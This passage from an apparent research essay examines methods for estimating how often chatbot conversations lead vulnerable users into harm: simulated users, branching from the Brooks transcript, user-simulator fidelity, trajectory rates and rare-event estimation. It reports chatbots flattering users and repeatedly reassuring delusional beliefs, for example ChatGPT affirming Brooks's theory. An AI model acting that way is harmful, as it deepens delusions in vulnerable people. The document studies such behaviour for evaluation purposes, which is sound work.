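| Kirgis and colleagues | Improvised | 20 exchanges | 56 conversations, 2 models |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Improvised, with a hidden goal | Up to 10 exchanges | 810 conversations, 9 models |
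| ImpactBench | Improvised, with a hidden goal and anchors | Up to 6 exchanges | 48,540 conversations, 10 models |

### How risk builds up

In Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, the chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. The rise was steepest with manic and psychotic users, and with users who wanted to depend on the chatbot or to glorify their condition. Unlike a curve from fixed-history tests, this rise was measured in conversations that the tested chatbots actually had.

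The rise may still have occurred either because the chatbot became less careful or because the simulated user wrote more extreme messages as it searched for a weakness. Mentally healthy control users with the same six intentions received much less concerning replies, so the user's condition clearly matters. But this comparison can't separate the two causes, because a vulnerable user's messages may also escalate faster than a healthy user's.

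The team sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, a gradual rise in risk, high risk from early on, and a rise followed by a recovery. The boundaries between the patterns are blurred, as the four groups scored 0.32 on a standard measure of separation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the groups overlap. The recoveries show that a bad reply in the middle of a conversation doesn't always lead to a worse one.

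Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each pairing of user and chatbot three times. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.75, so about three quarters of the variation in scores lay between pairings and a quarter between repetitions of the same pairing. This suggests that the same kind of user with the same chatbot usually ends up with a similar score. However, the pairings differed greatly, from a careful Claude with an anxious user to Grok with a manic one, which raises the correlation. The conversations also lasted only ten exchanges, which left little time for chance differences to grow.

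### Ten exchanges and ten thousand messages

The longest of these tests has 30 user messages. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) included the case of a man's plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II, which involved more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot. A test of six or ten exchanges can fit one or two requests for a reality check, whereas Brooks made more than 50.

In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, a longer history made some models riskier and others more protective, so a test of 12 messages, whether its result is good or bad, doesn't show what the same model would do after 500. This gives reason to doubt the argument in *The Psychogenic Machine* that if 12 messages are enough to produce harmful behaviour, a long and realistic conversation would very probably be worse.

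A simulation of 300 turns (150 exchanges) would cover much of that range. It could include a dozen reality checks separated by ordinary conversation. It could show whether a chatbot that refuses to confirm a theory at the fifth exchange still refuses at the 120th, and whether a recovery lasts.

The cost grows with the square of the length, because a model rereads the conversation for every message it writes. In a conversation of n exchanges, the chatbot and the simulated user together read

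n² + n(n − 1) = 2n² − n messages.

Counting rereads, the two models together read 190 messages in a conversation of 10 exchanges and 44,850 in one of 150. Suppose a message averages 250 tokens and both models cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The short conversation then costs about 17 cents and the long one about $29, not counting the judge. A hundred long conversations would cost about $2,900, and running all 810 conversations of Weilnhammer and colleagues at that length would cost about $23,000. Many companies charge less for text that a model has just read, so the actual cost could be much lower.

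Cost is therefore not a major obstacle in a lawsuit, but checking the results is harder. People would have to read a fair number of the long conversations, each about 55,000 words, to find out whether the judge had scored them properly and whether the simulated user had stayed in character.

Even 55,000 words is only about a twentieth of the million that Brooks and ChatGPT wrote. The simulation also leaves out anything that happened away from the screen, such as the lack of replies from the agencies Brooks had written to, unless the researcher adds it to the simulated user's script or state.

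### Branching from the recorded conversation

An investigator with a transcript can branch from it, keeping the recorded history up to a chosen turn and having a simulated user continue from there, instead of simulating the whole conversation. Branching begins like a fixed-history replay, with the same prefix and a newly sampled reply, but the new reply stays in the conversation and the simulated user answers it.

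The method is most useful with two branches from the same prefix. To study the reply of 19 May, an investigator would keep ChatGPT's actual answer in one branch and put in its place, in the other, a reply that takes the brother's worry seriously. The same chatbot and the same simulated Brooks would then continue both branches many times. If the endpoint is a message saying that he has written to a security agency, the comparison estimates

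P(endpoint | h, recorded reply) − P(endpoint | h, careful reply),

where h is the recorded prefix and both probabilities depend on the user model. Suppose 80 of 100 runs reach the endpoint in the first branch and 55 of 100 in the second. The difference is 25 points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 38. The interval allows for chance in the runs but not for a simulated Brooks who is more stubborn, or more easily persuaded, than the real one.

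Weilnhammer and colleagues branched roughly 500 of their simulated conversations at the first reply that the judge had scored 7 or higher. They excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 because only two of its 90 conversations contained such a reply.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply in a calmer tone and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning than fresh replies to the unchanged message. This comparison avoids the selection effect seen in DelusionEval. The experiment needs no reaction from the user, so an investigator could do the same in a fixed-history replay.

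The other experiment does need a simulated user. The team replaced the bad reply with a safer version and continued the conversation for five more exchanges, then compared it with a branch that kept the original reply. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version, and this advantage did not clearly fade over the five exchanges. But it averaged only 0.41 points on the ten-point scale, far too little to end the concerning behavior.

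Several features of the test may have kept the effect small. The simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure, so it had reason to keep pushing after a careful answer, whereas a real person might have stopped. The same chatbot that gave the bad reply also wrote all the later ones. The prefix still contained the chatbot's earlier replies, which may have outweighed a single correction.

A replay can replace one reply at the branch and let the same model continue, which tests the effect of a single lapse, or it can replace the model from that turn onwards, which tests whether a safer product could still have steered the conversation away from harm. If replacing the reply makes little difference and replacing the model makes a large one, the harm depended on how the model behaved throughout rather than on the one reply.

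Branching the conversation on 19 May keeps about two weeks of real messages, which also give the simulator many examples of how Brooks wrote and argued. But by then he was deep in the theory, and a better reply may have come too late. Branching on the first day could show whether the whole episode was avoidable, but the simulator would have to invent nearly all of Brooks's later messages. An investigator can branch at several points, perhaps one every few days, to see when the careful reply stops making a difference.

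Branches that start late in the conversation cost more per exchange, because both models have to process the real history each time. At the prices assumed above, 50 exchanges after a prefix that fills GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens would cost about $32 a run, or $6,400 for 100 runs of each of the two branches. Each run would continue a real conversation, but a program would write every word attributed to Brooks after the branch.

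## Whether a simulated user can stand in for the person in the transcript

Words that a program writes for Brooks are useful as evidence only if he would have written something similar. A claim that a simulated user is realistic can refer to any of three standards:

1. The surface standard: its messages look as if a person wrote them.
2. The population standard: many simulated users together behave like many real users, for example by arguing back or leaving equally often.
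3. The individual standard: it answers as this one person would, even after replies he never received.

Published tests mostly apply the surface and population standards, but branching from a real transcript requires the individual standard. Suppose that half of all users drop a theory when a chatbot contradicts it and the other half never do. A group of simulated users with the same split, all writing natural messages, would meet the surface and population standards but would not show which half Brooks belongs to.

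### Messages that look human

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) present realsim, a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones. They collected 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from job applications to mental health, in which a person took at least four turns on a single task. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. The team compared the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions, including message length, emotion, feedback and personal details.

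The real users wrote about 21 words per message, while the six simulators that relied on a prompt averaged between 60 and 300. The simulators also praised the chatbot more, expressed joy more often and disclosed more about their supposed lives. Liu and colleagues conclude that these simulators create too little of the friction that real people do, so tests that rely on them may make chatbots look better than they are.

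One of these problems got worse when the team replaced "a human user" with a more detailed, invented person suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. All three models that played the user then differed even more from real people in how much they disclosed. An investigator who fills a prompt with facts about Brooks may likewise get a simulated Brooks who keeps mentioning his business and his brother.

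The seventh simulator, UserLM, came closer to real users on most measures. Its developers had trained it on real user messages, some from the same public collection as the test conversations, which gave it an advantage. Its messages erred in the other direction on length, at about 12 words each.

People have also disagreed about how long a simulated delusional user's messages should be. One reader of an early test, who had studied transcripts of real spirals, objected that its simulated users wrote more than three sentences at a time with perfect spelling, when the most common real message is "yes" or "okay". He predicted that a more realistic user would widen the gap between GPT-4o and the Gemini models. Others replied that some people do write to chatbots in paragraphs, and that people with grand theories are known for long manifestos. The two views are partly compatible, because a user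 may paste in a manifesto at the start and then send short requests for approval, or may let the chatbot write the manifesto.

The length of a simulated user's messages matters because a user who types "yes" lets the chatbot decide where the conversation goes, while a long message gives a careful model more evidence that something is wrong. For a single incident, a mismatch in length is also the easiest flaw to fix, since the investigator can measure the person's messages in the transcript and instruct the simulator to write messages of similar length.

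A simulated user can word its messages much as a real person would and still behave differently. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) had simulators take over from the user partway through 150 real sessions, then compared the results with what the users had done. Showing the simulator examples of real people's messages brought its wording closer to the user's for 11 of 12 language models. The examples improved its feedback behaviour, such as when it signalled dislike, for only three of the ten models with complete results.

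### A realistic population

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested in *SimulatorArena* whether simulated users can replace people in evaluating chatbots. They recruited 107 people, who held 909 conversations with nine models while solving mathematics problems or writing documents. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes. Simulated users attempted the same tasks, and a language model rated the chatbots' performance.

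When the simulator had a profile of each person's knowledge and style, the ratings from simulated conversations correlated with the human ratings at 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for writing. Without a profile, the figures were 0.61 and 0.55. These are good results for ranking chatbots cheaply. But for mathematics, for example, Dou and colleagues calculated the correlation over 27 group averages, one for each combination of model and difficulty, because averaging removes much of the noise from individual conversations. Someone investigating a single incident needs to predict that variation between conversations.

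The same study shows how much the outcome depends on the person. In 34 pairs, two people happened to work on the same mathematics problem with the same model, and in 35% of these pairs one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. Some of that difference is due to chance in the model's replies, but the sessions averaged fewer than eight turns, which gave people far less room to diverge than three weeks of conversation would.

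Other tests suggest that simulated users differ from real ones in a consistent direction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators cooperated too readily, and when the chatbot made a mistake they changed course without complaining. As a result, the chatbot succeeded more often with them than with people.

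An agreeable simulated user makes every chatbot look better in a customer service test. In a test of delusional spirals, such a user could make a flattering chatbot look worse and a candid one look better, because the user would go along with both. The simulation could then exaggerate how much a careful reply would have helped.

A prompt can correct that bias on average without making the simulator right about each person. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations between a Chinese matchmaking company's sales chatbot and parents seeking a match for their children. Some of the parents later paid. At several points in each conversation, a simulator received the real history and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

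Simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who later bought and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Where real customers wrote that they were busy, simulated ones asked about the price. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error almost disappeared, but the simulator was now 0.19 points too reluctant for buyers and still 0.10 points too keen for non-buyers.

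Chen takes the remaining gap as proof that simulators can't portray the right customers as losing interest. The gap may partly be a selection effect, like the one that makes a replay look milder than a record chosen for its bad replies. Suppose two customers have the same history, but one writes "busy" and later doesn't buy, while the other asks the price and later buys. The best possible prediction from that history is a 50% chance of each message. If the results are then sorted by who bought, this prediction will seem to overstate the first customer's interest and understate the second's.

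On either reading, the simulator couldn't identify from the history which customer was about to leave. An investigator faces the same difficulty with Brooks and has only one person to study.

All these comparisons use fairly short conversations, and none tests whether a simulator behaves like people in the third week of a delusion. Small errors in how simulated users differ from each other could matter more over weeks of conversation. For example, if half of real users accept the first correction and the other half never accept any, a simulator that gives every user a 50% chance of accepting each correction matches the real acceptance rate after the first one. After five corrections, about 3% of simulated users still hold out, compared with half of real users.

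### Imitating one person

Researchers have tried to build "digital twins", language models that predict a person's answers from a lot of information about them. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given full personal data had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Twins given only a person's demographic details scored 0.746, and the difference from the full-data twins was not statistically significant. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.197.

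*Large Language Models as Digital Twins (2026)* reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many of the models stayed close to typical scores, which kept the average error low without capturing anything about the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits. These results are a reason not to assume that a language model given a long transcript will respond as Brooks would, although answering a questionnaire differs from arguing with a chatbot.

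Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, came closer to the incidents by building simulated users from people's own Reddit posts. They selected 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal, and matched them with people who didn't discuss mental health. For each person, they gave the small model GPT-5-nano five of that person's old posts and told it to imitate the style, then had it talk to GPT-5, Llama or Qwen for 34 turns.

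A classifier scored the text from 0 to 1 for language associated with delusions. For simulated users based on the mental health forums, the score rose during the conversation and averaged 0.72 to 0.75, depending on the chatbot. For the comparison group, it fell slightly and averaged 0.37 or 0.38. When the team gave the chatbot the user's current score before each reply, the score fell for the forum-based users too.

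To check the imitation against individuals, the team counted types of words, such as those for emotions or social life, and compared each simulated user's counts with those from posts by the person it imitated and by a random person from the same matched group. The average correlation was 0.75 to 0.80 with the right person and 0.61 to 0.70 with the random one. The simulated users therefore reflected something of each person's style, although much of the similarity would have been there for anyone in that group.

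This check does not show how the people would have reacted to a chatbot. The posts came from an April 2019 archive, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so none of them could contain a reply to it. GPT-5-nano may also have caused part of the rise in the score, because it had five unusual posts to imitate and may have elaborated on them regardless of what its partner wrote. Shimgekar and colleagues describe the conversations as stress tests, not faithful reproductions of real people.

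### Fitting a simulator to a transcript

An investigator with a long transcript can do better than five posts, and can measure how well the simulator predicts that person. The method is to build the simulator from one part of the transcript and test it on another:

1. Split the transcript by date. Use, say, the first 60% to build the simulator, the next 20% to adjust it, and lock away the rest.
2. At each user message in the locked part, give the simulator the real conversation up to that point and sample 50 possible messages.
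3. Have a judge sort these and the real message into a few categories fixed in advance, such as pressing on, expressing doubt, changing the subject and ending the chat.
4. Check how much probability the simulator gave to what the person actually did.

If q(c | h) is the share of samples in category c after history h, the score over n held-out messages is

S = (1/n) × Σ ln q(cₜ | hₜ),

where cₜ is the category of the real message. A score closer to zero is better. (To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the investigator adds a small amount to every share.)

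The score needs a baseline. If Brooks presses on in 80% of the locked messages and expresses doubt in the other 20%, a program that always predicts those shares scores −0.50 without using the conversation. A simulator that always assigns 90% probability to what he did next scores −0.11. The investigator should also test a simulator built from another person's transcript. If it predicts Brooks equally well, the simulator fitted to him has learned only how users behave in general.

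Information can leak from the locked part in several ways. Dou and colleagues drew each user's profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to imitate, which suits their purpose but isn't a held-out test. A persona based on the lawsuit would also leak information, because the lawyers who wrote the complaint knew how the three weeks ended. The language model's training data may also include the outcome, since newspapers have covered the case. A simulated Brooks who decides to email the National Security Agency might only be repeating that coverage.

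Predicting one message at a time is also easier than holding a conversation. *UserArena (2026)*, a benchmark for simulated online shoppers, therefore tests both whether a simulator makes the same next decision as the person, given the recorded state, and whether it behaves realistically when it runs freely for a whole session. For Brooks, an investigator could start a free run with the original ChatGPT at the beginning of the locked part, then compare the number of reality checks or the length of the simulated user's messages with those in the transcript.

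When the simulated user runs freely, the conversation also varies from one run to the next. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity (2026)* reports results for a single simulated conversation and for whichever of three was most faithful to the original. Once a replay branches off from the transcript, there is no original to compare it with, so only the single-run result indicates how well the method would work there.

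### Two users with the same transcript

Even a perfect held-out score covers only the kinds of reply that the chatbot actually gave. Imagine two users, Anna and Ben, who each spend three weeks discussing a theory with the same chatbot. Their transcripts are identical, and the chatbot reassures them at every reality check. If it had given one candid reply, Anna would have had a 90% chance of dropping the theory, and Ben a 10% chance.

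Fitting a simulator to Anna's transcript gives the same simulator as fitting one to Ben's, with the same score on the held-out messages. Replaying each conversation with a candid reply will then give the same result for both, so that result must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Let r be the probability that the user drops the theory after a candid reply. In the formula for the probability of a whole trajectory, the factor for each user message depends only on the recorded history before that message. The chatbot answered every reality check in these histories with reassurance, so r appears in none of the factors. The transcript is therefore equally probable whether r is 10% or 90%, and this would still be true if it included ten more weeks of reassurance.

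Two people so different would probably never write identical messages for three weeks. Anna might phrase her checks as real questions, while Ben might ask in a way that invites agreement. But a clue in the wording is useful only if we know how people who write like Anna react to candour. We can't learn that from her transcript, only from other people who did receive candid replies.

Researchers can learn how people react to different chatbots when the stakes are low. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) had 897 people shop for clothes with a chatbot. About a fifth of the tasks, chosen at random, went to a version that the team had deliberately made confusing and unhelpful. People reported frustration more often with this version (0.16 compared with 0.06). Because the team knew how people reacted to both versions, they could check whether a simulator adapts realistically to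 a chatbot unlike the one in its data. Simulators based on real conversations adapted more realistically than one that relied on a prompt alone, though none was fully realistic.

This gives some hope that fitted simulators can extrapolate to unfamiliar replies. But each shopper met only the good chatbot or the bad one, so the check works for the population and can't show how a particular shopper would have reacted to the other chatbot.

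A language model has been trained on text about many arguments, so it can predict how people generally take bad news. That prediction is better than none, but it will be the same for Anna and Ben.

### Narrowing down the possible reactions

The transcript can't determine r, so an investigator can vary it and check whether the conclusion still holds. In a hypothetical case, the user reaches the endpoint in 80% of runs after the recorded reply. The table shows what four user models would predict after a candid reply. All four react the same way to reassurance, so they fit the transcript equally well.

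| User model | Drops the theory after a candid reply | Reaches the endpoint if he doesn't drop it | Reaches the endpoint overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily persuaded | 90% | 80% | 8% |
| Undecided | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Stubborn | 10% | 80% | 72% |
| Defiant | 10% | 95% | 86% |

The candid reply improves the outcome by 8 to 72 points with the first three user models. It makes the outcome slightly worse with the defiant user, who becomes more determined when someone contradicts him. The investigator would need evidence against the defiant model before claiming that the reply would have helped.

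The investigator has to build stubborn and defiant simulated users deliberately. Using several language models to play the user isn't a substitute. The choice of model does matter, since *Flipping the Dialogue (2025)* found that the same chatbot performed worse with users played by UserLM than with users played by GPT-4o. But if most language models are too cooperative, as Zhou and colleagues found, ten of them may produce similar results and all be wrong about how a stubborn person would behave.

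The person's reactions to being contradicted are the best evidence for ruling out models of that person. The investigator should look for them in the chats, where even a caveat or a refusal counts as mild contradiction, and in emails and messages to friends. These reactions belong in the held-out part even if they come early. A simulator that correctly predicts a hundred reactions to praise but gets all three reactions to doubt wrong isn't fit for testing a candid reply.

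Such moments are rare, though, and they didn't occur at random. Brooks's brother spoke up because Brooks already seemed unwell, and Brooks's reaction reflected both his own stubbornness and ChatGPT's help. That reaction is therefore weak evidence of how he would have responded if ChatGPT had raised the same doubt.

Relatives and clinicians may know how the person reacted to being contradicted in other parts of his life. Their judgement has weaknesses too, because they know how events ended, and relatives may be parties to the lawsuit. An investigator can test them in the same way as the simulator, by showing them held-out points in the conversation and asking which of several messages the person sent next. Anyone who has already read the transcript could not take the full test.

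Researchers can also interview the user if he is still alive. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that interviews with many of the people who donated their chats corroborated the logs. But it is easier for people to remember what happened than to know what they would have done, especially after they have recovered from the belief in question.

### Experiments on people, and imitations of them

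The direct way to learn r would be to repeat the conversation with many similar people and give a random half of them candid replies. The other half would spend weeks receiving the replies suspected of causing delusions or suicides, and researchers would have to recruit people likely to be harmed by them. No ethics board should approve that, and consent doesn't solve the problem, because someone who is losing touch with reality may be unable to recognise when to withdraw.

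Researchers could run milder experiments, such as comparing two careful ways of disagreeing, with clinicians on call, or studying healthy volunteers who hold a harmless false belief. Either would provide some evidence about how people respond to correction from a chatbot, but applying the results to Brooks or Adam Raine would again require an assumption about how similar the participants were to them.

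Simulation avoids exposing anyone to harmful replies, which Shimgekar and colleagues count among its strengths, but accurately imitating a real person creates other problems. Adam Raine can't consent to a program that writes suicidal messages in his voice, or correct what it writes. His parents may agree on his behalf, but a teenager's private chats can contain things he chose not to tell them. An injured adult's chats also describe relatives and friends who never agreed to be in a simulator. In court, a fluent invented message could easily be mistaken for evidence of what the person thought.

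Anonymising the chats offers limited protection when a simulator is fitted to one person, because the fit depends on the details that identify him. Hong and colleagues had a model remove such details from every user query, which works for a benchmark of many users.

For many questions, the investigator doesn't need to imitate the person's voice. If the endpoint depends only on whether the user presses on, doubts or leaves, the user model can choose one of those reactions and express it in neutral wording. The parts that need real text can run on a computer the investigator controls, so the chats don't go to another AI company. A court can order the simulator deleted when the case ends.

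## Calculating a rate over whole conversations

A simulated user produces one conversation at a time. Before many such conversations can support a statement like "one in fifty ends in harm", the investigator has to specify what that figure describes. The trajectory rate is the probability

R = P(the conversation reaches E within T replies | M, U, h₀).

Here M is the chatbot's model with its settings, U is the user model, h₀ is the starting point (an empty chat or a recorded prefix), T is the maximum number of chatbot replies, and E is the endpoint. Changing any of the five can change R.

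*Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, shows how the rate can depend on the user model. It describes two tests of whether a language model refuses to give harmful answers throughout a three-question conversation. In one, the software picks each new question at random from those related to the last, and in the other it picks according to whether the model complied with the last question. The same language model could have a different rate in each test, and each rate would be correct for its own test.

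The test needs a rule for conversations that end early. If the simulated user leaves after 20 replies without reaching the harmful outcome, the run still counts as one that didn't reach it. Leaving such runs out would usually raise the rate, because short conversations have less time to reach that outcome. The rate per chat can also be far lower than the rate over a person's whole use of the product. If one chat in 1,000 reaches the harmful outcome, a person who has 200 independent chats has an 18% chance of reaching it at least once.

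### Endpoints in the chat and outside it

Some endpoints concern the model's conduct, such as telling the user that he has broken the world's encryption. A judge can look for this reply in the transcript of any run without having to decide what the user believes. The rate still depends on the user model, because the user's messages lead up to the reply.

Other endpoints concern the simulated user's state, such as a conviction score above 90 out of 100. The number of runs that exceed 90 depends on the programmer's rule for updating the score as well as on the chatbot's replies. If the simulated user is an improvising persona, the endpoint has to be something the persona writes, such as a statement that it is now certain of the theory.

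The harms in the lawsuits are real-world events, such as a lost career or a death, which researchers can't observe in a simulation. A simulated Brooks can write that he has emailed the National Security Agency, but he hasn't sent an email. Suppose that 40% of runs end with this message, and that 10% of real people who write such a message have sent the email. The rate of sending the email would then be 4%. The simulation can provide only the 40%, and the 10% would have to come from records of real people.

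The investigator must also choose whether to count every conversation that reaches E at any time or only those still at E when they end. Some of the simulated conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues studied became risky and then recovered. These would count under the first rule but might not under the second.

Sometimes no single reply marks the endpoint. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every exchange stays below the safety threshold but the session as a whole becomes unsafe. Fifty mild reassurances could fit that description. A suitable endpoint might be "ten reassurances without one suggestion to ask an expert", and a judge would have to read the whole conversation to check it.

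### Why per-turn rates don't convert directly

If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 300 is

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%.

This calculation assumes that every conversation carries the same risk. Suppose instead that half of all conversations have a 1% risk per reply and the other half have none. The average risk at the outset is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one harmful reply is 95% in the risky conversations and zero in the others, or about 48% overall. A test that measured only the average couldn't distinguish this case from one in which every conversation carries the same risk.

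Measuring the risk later in the conversation can also mislead. After 100 replies, most of the risky conversations have already had a harmful reply. The average risk among the remaining conversations is only about 0.27%, so the chatbot seems to have become safer even though the risk in each conversation hasn't changed.

A third possibility is that one bad reply makes the next more likely, as Mehta and colleagues' model of the Stanford chats suggests. Suppose the risk is 0.25% after a good reply and 50% after a bad one. Bad replies still make up about 0.5% of all replies in the long run, but they come in runs of two on average. The chance of at least one in 300 replies falls to about 53%, while the chance of five in a row rises to 4.5%, from about one in a billion if replies were independent. Brooks's lawyers describe an unbroken series of reassurances, so a run of bad replies is closer to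 the alleged harm than a single one.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, using rules such as not flattering the user and not claiming human experiences. xAI's Grok 4.7 broke the rule being checked in 13.8% of 3,147 checks, but it broke at least one rule on 32.2% of the messages. With about 3.25 checks per message, independent violations would have produced a figure of roughly 38%, about six points higher. Violations may cluster on the same messages, and the uneven number of checks per message would also lower the figure. These checks apply several rules to one reply, while a rate over a whole conversation applies one rule to several replies, but the calculation is the same.

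One conversion is always correct:

R = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T).

Here λₜ is the chance of reaching the endpoint at reply t, averaged over the conversations that haven't reached it earlier, with a chance of zero for any that have already ended. Fixed-history replay doesn't measure λₜ, because it uses the recorded history, which another model may have written and in which the endpoint may already have occurred. The per-turn forecasts in Deployment Simulation don't measure it either, because they average over all the histories found in ordinary use.

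If someone can prove a limit on the risk at every step, they can guarantee a minimum chance that the whole conversation stays safe. For example, if the chance of a safe reply is at least 99.5% after every possible safe history, then the chance of 300 safe replies in a row is at least 22%, whether or not the replies are independent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calls this the naive bound and notes that it shrinks exponentially with length. The paper sorts the stages of a conversation into types and bounds the risk within each type and at each change of type, which can roughly double the guaranteed chance. This is still too low to be useful for long conversations, because the naive bound at 1,000 replies is 0.7% and doubling it gives only about 1.4%.

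### Running the whole conversation many times

The simplest way to estimate R is to run the complete conversation many times and count how often it reaches the endpoint. If 30 of 100 runs do, the estimate is 30%, with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval from 21% to 40%.

If none of the 100 runs reaches the endpoint, the upper 95% limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. The lower limit is zero, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls trivial. The result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about one in 34 runs.

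At 300 replies per run, these 100 runs require 30,000 chatbot replies and as many messages from the simulated user. At the prices assumed earlier for simulated conversations, one run would cost about $114 and all 100 about $11,400, if the model's context window is large enough. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs and cost about $340,000, though discounts for text the model has just read could reduce that cost considerably.

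The exact interval requires independent runs that all follow the same probabilities. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the interval to software that makes a series of decisions, and draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run. For a chatbot, the investigator has to open a fresh session each time, keep memories from one run out of the next, and make sure the company doesn't change the model halfway through.

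*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) presents a method that reuses the early part of a conversation and branches where the chatbot's behaviour is likely to vary. This finds more kinds of behaviour for the same cost, but the branches are not independent, because chance events in their shared beginning affect all of them. Choosing branch points for variety also makes unusual outcomes more common in the sample. The share of harmful branches is therefore not an estimate of R.

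Published tests rarely repeat one set-up often enough to estimate its rate. ImpactBench, by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, has only one conversation for each combination of scenario and model, so it can estimate an average over its scenarios but not how often any one of them would go wrong. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, ran three conversations for each pairing of user profile and chatbot. Even if none of the three goes wrong, the upper limit on that pairing's rate is 63%. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight exchanges.

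### Estimating rare outcomes in stages

Direct simulation becomes impractical when the outcome is rare. For a rate of one in 1,000, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate takes about 100,000 runs. The investigator can instead break the path to the endpoint into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose the endpoint is a message saying that the user has written to a security agency, and the investigator sets two milestones on the way to it.

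1. Start 1,000 conversations and run each until the chatbot calls the theory a genuine discovery or the conversation ends. If 200 reach this milestone, the first probability is 0.2.
2. Save those 200 conversations as they stood at that moment, along with any hidden state of the simulated user. Draw 1,000 starting points from them at random, with repeats, and continue until the user writes that he is certain of the theory. If 100 get there, the second probability is 0.1.
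3. Save these 100 and continue from them in the same way. If 50 of 1,000 runs reach the endpoint, the third probability is 0.05.

The estimate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. If the continued runs were independent, its standard error would be about 18% of the estimate. Direct simulation would need about 31,000 complete runs to reach that precision, compared with the 3,000 partial runs used here. In practice the error is larger, because runs continued from the same saved conversation have the same earlier turns and so are not independent.

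Software can also choose the milestones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version in which the program scores each sample by how close it is to the rare event, discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest and varies the copies.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a related method to estimate how often randomly constructed prompts make a model write at extreme length or repeat itself. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They stress that each probability depends on their chosen set of prompts as well as the model, and doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A rate calculated over whole conversations has the same limitation, because it depends on the user model as well as the chatbot.

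Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query in such a test was to produce a given behaviour. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries. Both this study and the one by Eshra and colleagues deal with single queries, but an incident like Brooks's involves hundreds of linked replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the study of rare events in these models as "still in its infancy".

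Badly chosen stages can make the result very wrong, because the calculation counts only conversations that pass every milestone. Suppose that another 0.4% of conversations reach the endpoint although the chatbot never calls the theory a discovery, perhaps because it just helps with the letters. The true rate is then 0.5%, five times the estimate of 0.1%, and extra runs would not reveal the error.

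A milestone can also be a poor predictor of what follows. If only three of the 200 saved conversations can lead any further, all later runs descend from those three, so even if 50 runs reach the endpoint, the estimate rests on three independent cases. Repeating the whole procedure several times exposes this problem because the results will vary widely.

The second probability has to be an average over all the ways in which simulated conversations reach the first milestone. Brooks's transcript is a real conversation that had already passed the early milestones, but it represents only one of those ways. If his history was unusually intense, starting the later stages from it would give too high a figure, and multiplying that figure by 0.2 would overstate the rate over whole conversations.

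### Reweighting conversations that real people had

All the methods so far need a simulated user. Researchers who have many logged conversations between real people and an old model can instead use those to estimate how often a new model would lead to the endpoint. They give more weight to the conversations that the new model would have been more likely than the old model to produce. In machine learning, this is a form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one way of making decisions from records of another.

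The probability of a trajectory is a product of the model's factors and the user's factors. Dividing the new model's version of this product by the old model's gives the weight

w = ∏ₜ new(aₜ | hₜ) / old(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything before reply aₜ. The user's factors are the same in both products, so they cancel. The estimated rate is the average over all logged conversations of w for those that reached the endpoint and zero for the rest. Nobody has to know how people react to a sceptical reply, because the logs contain their reactions.

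Suppose, for example, that one reply decides the outcome. The old model reassured the user in 800 of 1,000 conversations, and 80 of those users reached the endpoint. It was sceptical in the other 200, and four of those users reached it. The new model reassures 40% of the time instead of 80%, so each reassured user gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each of the others a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The new model's estimated rate is

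(80 × 0.5 + 4 × 3) / 1,000 = 5.2%,

compared with 8.4% under the old model.

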